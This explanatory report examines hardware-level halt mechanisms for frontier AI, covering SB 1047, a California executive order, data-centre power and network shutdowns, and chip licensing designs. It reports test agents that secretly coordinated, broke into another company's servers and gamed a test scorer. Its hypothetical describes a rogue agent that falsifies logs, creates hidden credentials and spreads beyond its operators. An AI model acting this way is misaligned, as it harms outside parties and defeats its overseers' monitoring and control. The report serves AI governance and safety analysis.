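# Hardware-level halt mechanisms and third-party red-teaming as conditions for deploying frontier AI models

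## The proposal and where it came from

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under one proposal for governing them, the company that trains such a model could not release it until it had met two conditions. First, the company would need a working hardware-level halt, which stops the model through chips, machines, buildings or electrical power rather than through the model's own software. Second, the model and its safeguards would have to undergo third-party red-teaming, in which people from outside the company attack them in search of weaknesses.

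Neither safeguard is yet standard in the form the proposal calls for. As of late 2026, on-chip halt mechanisms are mostly designs. Outside testers examine frontier models, but largely because developers choose to let them. Lawmakers have written several bills about a "kill switch", the popular name for any emergency halt. Most would require developers to be able to shut a model down but do not specify that the mechanism must be in hardware.

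The chip mechanism and the legal requirement also have different histories. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed an AI chip that would run only with a valid authorisation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* calls this the "ultimate kill switch". The legal requirement developed in California, where the governor vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed an executive order two years later, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company.

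### Training, weights and copies

A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. During training, a program runs huge amounts of data through the model, repeatedly measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on additional data, usually on a much smaller scale.

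Training a frontier AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on specialised processors called AI chips. The California Legislature wrote a bill that covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also defined a "computing cluster" as a group of machines on a very fast shared network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with the minimum capacity would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. Real clusters run more slowly than that, so they would take longer.

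Once training ends, the model's weights are stored in a file. To run the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of AI chips, which compute an output for each input. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can do it. Each copy can handle only so many requests at a time, so a developer with many users runs copies on many machines at once. A developer can also use one set of weights to start thousands of agents, which are models that work through a task on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

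AI has "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, contrasted it with a factory, where one big switch cuts power to every machine. For AI, he called the idea "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". How hard it is to stop a model depends heavily on who holds the machines. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that stopping a model on servers that a company controls is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but that stopping one worldwide would be almost impossible.

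Deployment means making a model available for use. It is external when outsiders can use the model, for instance through a chat service, and internal when only the developer can, such as to write its own code or run research. A condition on release, read narrowly, applies only to external deployment. The California Legislature set its requirements at an earlier point. A developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause catastrophic harm, and put safeguards in place, before any use beyond training and reasonable evaluation. That wording covers a developer's everyday internal use but not a model still under test, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test.

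### Ability, duty and authority

Arguments about kill switches often fail to distinguish between the ability to halt a model, the duty to halt it and the authority to order a halt. The ability is a technical matter of whether someone can stop every running copy of the model, and how fast. The duty is a rule that sets out when the developer must do so. The authority is a legal power that lets one party, usually a government, compel another to halt the model.

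Any of these can exist without the others. A developer may have complete control of its servers but no obligation to ever switch them off. A government may have the power to order a shutdown that the developer cannot carry out because copies of the weights have spread to machines it does not own. A developer may also have promised to stop under certain conditions but have no tested way to do so.

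Most proposals start by requiring the ability to shut a model down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require developers to maintain that ability. Vermeer doubts that this is enough. He told Hall that even where a switch is easy to build, companies have little incentive to use it, because a shutdown would hurt their operations and competitive position. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, argued in the same article that a halt depends on companies deciding in advance how they will respond when something goes wrong, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer". If they are right, a developer could comply with a law that requires only a working switch and still have strong reasons to delay using it.

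### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses of the California Legislature in late August 2024. Its main term for a halt was "full shutdown", which meant ending a covered model's training and the operation of that model and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies and fine-tuned versions. The definition covered only models "controlled by a developer", so it excluded copies that other people ran on their own machines from published weights.

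Before training began, a developer would have needed the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It would also have had to write a safety protocol describing in detail the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and to ensure that its staff followed the protocol as written. The developer would thus have had a duty to halt the model, but under conditions it set itself. When carrying out a shutdown, it would have had to consider, as appropriate, whether the sudden loss of the model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

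The California Legislature's bill placed a separate requirement on companies that operate computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. This was the closest the bill came to a hardware-level halt, since the operator would act on the machines, not the model, but the bill did not prescribe any mechanism in the chips themselves. The state's Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask a judge for an injunction.

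SB 1047 would have required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, with access to unredacted documents. Developers would have run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and been required to record them in enough detail for others to repeat. The bill would not have required them to let a third party try to break the model before release. It is therefore a much closer precedent for the halt requirement than for the red-teaming requirement.

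Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting to how it determined which models to cover. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that choosing models by training cost and computing power risked giving the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large one. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Newsom never mentions the shutdown clause in the message, so the veto is poor evidence that he opposed a kill switch as such.

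### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given vulnerable software and must retrieve a hidden string of data, a "flag", to prove that it has broken in. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it intended to be sealed, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full capability. Some tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves.

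OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Of the tens of thousands it launched from 8 July, about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model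 OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. But a month later, METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had already obtained the correct flag illegitimately and, according to their reasoning logs, assumed the scorer would disqualify them for it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained the flag.

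METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read about 1,300 logs of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published text. There was so much material that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the communication. They did not examine OpenAI's response, for which the main source is OpenAI itself. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its key findings. Platformer pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish this much.

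OpenAI's own chronology bears on the difference between being able to halt a run and having a duty to do so. On 27 June, eleven days before the runs that reached Hugging Face were launched, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, responders traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required". On 5 July, after an outage, the company took the affected system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the cyber tests two days later. The next alert that led to action came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Many of the agents' runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish.

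OpenAI then halted the models in stages. On 19 July it began stopping the active ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July it blocked the test altogether. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

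Before 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped the runs but did not, because the people on call judged it unnecessary or did not know what was happening. A switch built into the chips would not have helped, since nobody had decided to stop the runs. The next ten days are better evidence for those who worry about whether developers can stop their models at all. OpenAI wanted to stop a family of models running on its own machines, and it took until 29 July to find the last running version. Axios reports that OpenAI now requires its responders to pause the activity when its monitoring system raises an alarm, unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

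### Order N-9-26

Newsom took up the kill switch again on 18 September 2026, when he signed executive order N-9-26. The order followed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure of intrusions by its own models. One of Anthropic's researchers had also resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans, and several heads of AI companies had endorsed slower development. In *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, Kuang (2026) presents the order as a change of mind under growing public alarm, since some of its measures had been in the bill Newsom vetoed.

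The order directs the state's Government Operations Agency, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, to convene experts and recommend changes in the law by 16 November. It does not itself require any developer to install a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists what the recommendations should cover. One item is a kill switch for frontier models, with an "independent verification organization" to check continuously that it works. These organisations are private bodies that assess AI systems under a framework California created the week before the order, in a law called SB 813. Other items would place one of these bodies inside each frontier developer for regular audits and evaluations, and would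 add loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the state's definition of a critical safety incident.

Five days later Newsom named four advisers. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them as Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on legal and technical systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The resulting report, which the state published on 16 November, also recommended that officials gain the power to order a shutdown.

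The order gives outsiders a larger role in the halt than SB 1047 would have. The bill would have required developers to be able to halt their models and an auditor to check their compliance once a year, while the idea Newsom sent to his experts is that an outside body would verify continuously that the switch works. The governor's office called the device an "emergency shutoff", which could describe a software or a hardware control.

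## Where an AI system can be stopped: model, network, building and power

### Degrees of halt

A halt stops a model from running or stops its training, wholly or in part. The mildest form is throttling, which slows a model down, for instance by giving it fewer chips or accepting fewer requests. Suspending a model stops it but keeps everything needed to resume. Shutting it down ends every running copy and, in the strict sense, also keeps anyone from starting another. Ending every copy can take much longer than stopping the first ones. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found the last running version of that family of models ten days after it stopped the first runs.

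Halts also differ in the activity they stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between restricting training, inference (the running of a trained model) and post-training (further training that adapts a finished model). The paper points out that once a dangerous model exists, controls on training matter less and a government would have to concentrate on inference. A halt can also apply to only some users, or even to a single customer's account. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in 2026 to suspend access to its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for foreign nationals, including those at allied institutions, and later reversed the order.

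Most halts are reversible as long as the weights survive. An operator can reload them, and a training run can resume from the last saved copy. Deleting the weights is permanent only if nobody has another copy. A halt cannot undo what the model has already done. For example, switching off OpenAI's machines would not have removed the code that its agents had put on Hugging Face's servers.

### Levels and rungs

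Jessica Ji and five colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sort halts by where they act, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) calls these places "intervention levels". They include the chips and buildings a model needs, and the software and communications links it acts through. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", a party that has technical control over the switch but may have neither developed the technology nor own it.

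A halt at any level can be narrow or broad. An operator can block a single internet address or sever the connections among many, and can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the entire building. Whoever orders a halt therefore has to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to confirm that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block his access without affecting other customers. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions at once, which Feldgoise and colleagues expect to need more coordination.

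*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, ranks possible responses to a loss of control, starting with the most precise and least costly. Loss of control here means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The paper excludes misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because in those cases the authorities can order an owner to act.

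| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
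| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | There are many private parties to reach, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the country |

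Revoking credentials can stop one agent without affecting other users, whereas shutting down a model stops it for everyone, including people who may depend on it. The Indian Express (2026) warns that an abrupt shutdown of AI systems could disrupt daily life because power grids and financial systems are interconnected.

The case for a halt mechanism in the machines or the building rests on how these software controls could fail. Colgan and colleagues name four possibilities: the developer refuses to act, cannot act, has lost its credentials and monitoring to the system, or cannot get agreement in time that control has been lost. The last reflects a gap in current practice, since RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the safety frameworks companies publish have no clear thresholds for escalating such an incident. An adversarial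 system could also cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing staff or by feeding them false monitoring data, so they should not be treated as independent. Some hardware controls are vulnerable too. If staff operate a building's power switches over a computer network, an agent that has taken over the network may be able to block the order.

### Stopping a data centre

According to Barnett and colleagues, shutting down an AI system is fairly straightforward technically if it is confined to data centres. In preliminary estimates from July 2025, they judged that data-centre controls faced no technological hurdles, while restrictions built into chips lacked even working prototypes. On these estimates, controls at data centres are much more feasible in the near term than controls in chips.

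A data centre operator can switch off individual racks of machines, or disconnect them from the network, without affecting the rest. To do that, the operator has to know which machines the model is using. Copies of a widely used model often run at several sites, so the less anyone knows about where a rogue agent is running, the more machines they have to switch off.

Switching off a whole data centre also stops everything else in it, which adds to the reluctance Vermeer described. He told USA Today that a shutdown exposes a company to legal liability and angry customers, and that it may not be rational for the people in charge of the switch ever to use it unless they are liable for the damage when they don't.

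Unlike cutting the power, cutting the network leaves the machines and the agent running, but the agent can no longer reach its targets or copy itself elsewhere. If the agent does its damage online, this achieves most of what a shutdown would. An operator who can do both should cut the network first, because any delay between discovering the agent and stopping the machines gives it time to spread.

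A cooperating operator can disconnect its own site. Without its help, the authorities would have to go to the companies that carry traffic in and out of the building and to the exchanges where networks meet. Colgan and colleagues consider this unreliable because the authorities would have to reach many private parties to block every path. Cutting the building's network connection also disconnects every other customer inside, unless the operator can separate the agent's machines from theirs.

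### Cutting the power

Cutting all electricity to a site would stop any software running there, but disconnecting the site from the grid may not be enough, because data centres have backup equipment to keep their machines running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power did this, and conclude that cutting a site off the grid is "at best a weak backstop".

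At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centres. The line's automatic controls kept trying to reconnect it, which caused six faults in 82 seconds. Voltage in the area dipped for less than a tenth of a second each time, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, established that the data centres' own protection systems had disconnected all of it, not the utility's equipment.

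The review describes how sites switch to backup power. When the voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply takes over at once. Most designs use batteries, either in a large unit serving a section of the building or in many small units in the racks. The batteries need only last until a generator starts. In another design, a spinning flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Some sites also count disturbances and, after, say, three within a minute, stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. That is largely why about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours on that July evening, long after the voltage had recovered.

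A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took another high-voltage line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing nearly 3,000 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group to switch. In all, demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts without warning, according to PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States. It was the largest event of its kind that PJM had recorded, but its operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes and the grid suffered no significant harm.

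The grid coped with losing many data centres at once, which could give some comfort to a government that wanted to disconnect one. Stopping the machines is harder, because backup power starts automatically when grid power is lost, without any decision by staff or an AI. Neither NERC nor PJM reports what the servers were computing or how long the generators could have lasted, so the events do not show that every site running frontier models could keep operating after a disconnection. The US government does, however, treat backup generation as a practical substitute for the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators and leave more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

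To cut all power, someone has to stop the generators and disconnect the batteries as well. That normally requires the operator's help or control of the building. An operator willing to help could switch off the right machines directly, so disconnecting the site from the grid would add little. If the operator refuses, disconnecting the grid may not stop the machines, though it could put pressure on the operator as the generators run down their fuel. But fuel lasts for hours or days, and a dangerous agent could do a great deal in that time.

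### Why the sites are smaller than the training cluster

So far we have assumed that the location of the machines is known. A frontier training run is relatively easy to find because it occupies an enormous cluster for weeks or months. Running a trained model takes far less computing power. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that can run a given system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

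Serving a model for a single task takes far less computation than training it. Training processes trillions of pieces of text, called tokens, whereas serving only runs the model forward, with its weights fixed, on the text the task requires. As a rule of thumb, serving takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses a trillion weights would need about two trillion operations per token. At that rate, SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would be enough to process 50 trillion tokens. A single agent working through 100 tokens a second would take nearly 16,000 years to process that many.

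A developer needs huge data centres to serve millions of people, but a rogue agent needs to run only one or a few copies of itself, which takes a modest group of AI chips with enough memory to hold the weights. A register of the largest data centres would help the authorities stop a training run, but it could easily omit the site where an escaped model was running.

### A fine-tuned agent on leased machines

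Colgan and colleagues consider cutting power to a moderately capable system that runs on identifiable machines but that its developer cannot shut down. They set aside civilisational emergencies, in which they reason that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In their hypothetical case, a developer licenses the weights of a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm. The firm fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building whose operator provides space, power and network connections to many tenants. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and then starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees.

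Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm falsified logs. Revoking the agent's credentials also fails, since it has created more under the firm's verified billing account and nobody has a complete list. The developer cannot shut the model down either, because its licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the machines.

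The colocation operator is in a better position because it controls the electricity and cables that feed the firm's machines, and could isolate those machines without affecting its other tenants. But someone would first have to trace the attacks to that building and convince the operator that a paying customer was the source. If the operator refused, a court could order it to act, but that would take time. Cutting the network from outside would require the help of every carrier that serves the building. Disconnecting the building from the grid would switch all the tenants' machines to backup power, including those running the agent.

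In this case, someone at the facility who can reach the right racks therefore has the best chance of halting the system. If the operator objects, the law makes a quick halt unlikely. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) points out that the authorities might eventually get a court order to disconnect a data centre, but that an agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

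The example assumes that the agent cannot quickly move to other machines. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves, and they acknowledge that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. That condition is hard to meet because their hypothetical agent has access to hundreds of outside networks. It helps that a frontier model will not run on an ordinary office computer and that few hospitals or utilities have the chips for it. But an agent that is collecting money could try to rent suitable machines under a false name. A power shutdown is therefore useful only against a system that is dangerous enough to justify it but cannot move before the power goes off.

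The developer could have prevented part of the problem by offering the model only through its own servers, or by licensing the weights only on condition that the agent could be stopped remotely. SB 1047 would not have required either step, because it was limited to models under the developer's control. To cover such cases, a release condition would have to apply to licensed copies as well.

### Copies, open weights and interchangeable models

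Once copies of an AI system are running elsewhere, stopping them depends on finding them. Barnett and colleagues suggest, for example, tracing a rogue system through its internet addresses and then shutting down the hardware behind them. In the best case, the system has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate. In a worse case, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and finding them all could be "effectively impossible". Barnett and colleagues therefore also propose slowing the spread through measures such as stricter identity checks by cloud providers and financial services. These would make it harder for an agent to rent new machines but would not stop copies already running.

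The remaining options are drastic. Vermeer assessed some of them for RAND in 2025, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear explosion far above the ground is meant to damage electronics over a wide area. He found its effect on an AI highly uncertain because shielding varies so much, and thought the damage to infrastructure and the risk of nuclear escalation would probably rule it out in all but the most extreme circumstances. Shutting down the internet might slow a rogue AI's spread, but it would severely disrupt essential services and probably not work fully, because the network has so many alternative routes. Neither is a safeguard that a developer could be asked to install.

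A model can also become hard to halt without escaping, if its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy them, remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and run the result on their own machines. RAND notes that people can modify such models with little oversight, which makes warning signs harder to detect. An operator can still switch off any copy it finds, but no owner can halt the rest. Researchers have proposed models that run only on specific hardware, so that a leaked or published copy would be useless elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider that idea technologically immature, whereas limiting the release of dangerous weights needs no new technology.

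An agent can also keep running after losing its model. It consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run across several computers. If one company cuts off its model, the harness can send the same task to a competitor's model, or to a Chinese one if no American model is available. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a halt.

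That goes too far for agents that depend on commercial models. The harness can do very little without a model, and it needs an account with each company whose model it uses. The companies could share what they know about the agent and close its accounts, and a replacement model might refuse the task or perform it badly. But closing accounts will not be enough if the harness can switch to a published model running on a private machine. In either case, a switch in one developer's data centre stops only that developer's contribution to the agent.

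A hardware-level halt is therefore well suited to stopping a large training run, or a model that runs only in known data centres whose operators will act. It may also stop an agent on leased machines if someone finds it before it spreads. It cannot recall published weights, and it can stop hidden copies or an agent that changes models only on the machines people manage to find. The timing of a release condition matters as much as the halt mechanism, because a developer has the most power to halt a model while it holds every copy, and may permanently lose that power when it releases the weights.

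## How a chip could be made to stop

An operator can switch off racks in a known building, but only if it is willing. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed building a halt mechanism into AI chips themselves, so that it would work even if the owner refuses to cooperate or the authorities cannot find the machines. Much of this work began with US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A smuggled chip that stopped working after a few weeks would be worth little to the smuggler. A government could use the same mechanism to halt a frontier model by withdrawing permission to operate from the chips it runs on.

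### Why a stop message is weak

The simplest design is a chip that switches itself off when it receives a command. But the command has to pass through equipment that the chip's owner controls, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner could block it. The owner could filter the network traffic or run the chips in a shielded room with no outside connection. A cryptographic signature would prove that the command was genuine but would not stop the owner from blocking it.

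A chip can be designed to run only while it has a valid licence, which expires unless renewed. The authority that issues licences can then halt the chip by declining to renew. If the owner disconnects the chip, it can't receive renewals and stops when its licence expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes this as a deadman's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. Petrie and colleagues consider refusal to renew the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

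They assume that the chips' owner opposes the halt. A developer that wants to stop its own model can send a command, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A command also works faster, because the chips do not have to use up their existing permission first. The command could still fail if the model had gained control of the network carrying it.

### Signatures, challenges and counters

A licence is a small file that the owner passes to the chip, so the chip uses a digital signature to detect forgeries. The authority computes a signature for each licence using a private key, which is a secret number. The chip has the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to produce them. If the owner changes anything in the licence, the signature no longer matches. Taking the chip apart does not help the owner forge a licence, because the public key inside it is not secret.

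A signature alone does not prevent an owner from reusing a licence. One remedy is for the chip to generate a one-time random number, called a nonce. The owner sends the nonce to the authority, which signs a licence valid only for that nonce, and the chip rejects any other licence. Alternatively, the authority can number its licences, and the chip can record the highest number it has accepted and accept only higher ones. This requires a counter that the owner cannot lower. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the owner could restore an earlier copy of its contents. A counter made of microscopic fuses can only go up, because blowing a fuse is permanent.

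Some designs put the licence check in the chip's firmware, the low-level software it loads at startup. Secure boot verifies the manufacturer's signature before any firmware runs, which prevents the owner from substituting firmware without the check. The manufacturer will also have signed older versions that lack the check, so the chip needs rollback protection too, which uses a protected counter to set the oldest version the chip will accept.

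### Operating licences

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and a current licence issued for that chip alone. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The firmware requirement would force owners to install fixes for newly found security flaws.

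CNAS compares these licences to the keys that unlock commercial software. Much of the technology is already in use. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses similar ones to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS expects protecting against such attackers to be the main technical challenge.

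A chip's licence can expire after a set time or a set amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests counting operations or memory transfers, with the chip either shutting down or running at reduced capacity once the count reaches a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND scheme that cuts a chip to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. In a commercial parallel, Intel controls access to features of its processors through Intel On Demand.

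A fallback to 1% of normal speed would end most large training runs but might leave a model usable. At that speed, 100,000 chips that normally do 4×10^14 useful operations a second each would together need about eight years to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. But the same chips could still produce 200,000 tokens a second from a trillion-weight model that needs two trillion operations per token. That equals the output of 2,000 agents working at 100 tokens a second, although each agent would run far more slowly than before. A regulator that had to stop the model completely would need the chips to shut down.

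### A licence check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update, without changing the hardware. Each licence states which chip it is for, its own serial number and how many clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is the basic step in a chip's timing, so counting cycles comes close to counting hours of use. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over eight days at 1.41 billion cycles a second, the clock rate of Nvidia's A100 chip.

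The check would run as follows:

1. After secure boot, the chip searches its memory for a licence.
2. It verifies the signature, confirms that the licence is for this chip, and checks that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowed cycles to a meter. If no licence passes, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
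4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and searches for another licence.

Two hardware features are essential to this design: secure boot with rollback protection, and protected memory for the chip's identity and its record of used licences. Petrie gives medium importance to three others: duplicate meters that the chip can compare to detect interference, physical features that reveal or resist tampering, and attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own state. Attestation would help stop owners from stockpiling licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, because the regulator could demand proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before granting more.

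Petrie infers that Nvidia's H100 chip has what the design needs, because its product brief mentions secure boot and rollback protection. He could not tell how much protected memory was free, and suggests it might be tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life could accept a new licence only every 18 days on average. Frequent restarts would use up the bits faster, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance and needs a new licence. A chip without enough protected memory could send out a nonce each time it started and wait for a matching licence, but this would make the system more complicated.

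Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that the mechanism could be in use within a year. He warned that he lacked the chip details needed for an accurate estimate, but he thought the engineering was simpler than for the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari still placed hardware-enforced licensing among the ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes, though Petrie may have been right about the engineering.

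### Thousands of switches in one chip

An attacker who defeats a firmware check at one of its few points of failure may unlock the whole chip. Petrie responded in 2025 with a design that builds thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, into the chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work and needs its own permission to keep that part running.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and does not operate. Each block has a circuit that uses random noise to generate a 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the authority, which signs a licence for each. Each block checks the signature on its licence against a public key fixed in its wiring and, if the signature is valid, adds to its allowance. Every operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops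 operating until another licence arrives.

A block's job can be very simple, such as performing additions or sending each packet of data left or right according to the first digit of its address, but the chip must be unable to compute correctly without it. A designer would also have to make sure that every route through the chip includes a block. Otherwise, an owner could adapt programs to use only the parts that still worked.

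Because the blocks are spread throughout the chip, an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Petrie notes that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. Reusing an old licence is also very unlikely to work, because with 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches any used by a million chips over five years is less than one in 10^25.

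Redundancy does not protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. Someone who could forge signatures, for instance, could satisfy every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs in each chip. Some blocks could replace the random nonce with a counter, which would use about 2,000 one-way memory bits for daily licences over five years. Others could use a different kind of cryptography, or none, and compare the licence with a long list of secret bits that the manufacturer had given to the authority. Variety would not help if a thief obtained the authority's keys. Petrie suggests limiting that risk by requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips.

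The circuits take up little room. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. They could still complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate customer's work. Each renewal would also send about 10 kilobytes of nonces out of the building. Operators who isolate their machines from every network might object to even this small amount, since someone could hide stolen information in it.

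### Rules for particular kinds of work

Refusing a general operating licence stops everything a chip is doing, including work unrelated to the dangerous model. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are meant to allow more precise control. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the mechanism without permanently disabling the chip, even through highly sophisticated tampering, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

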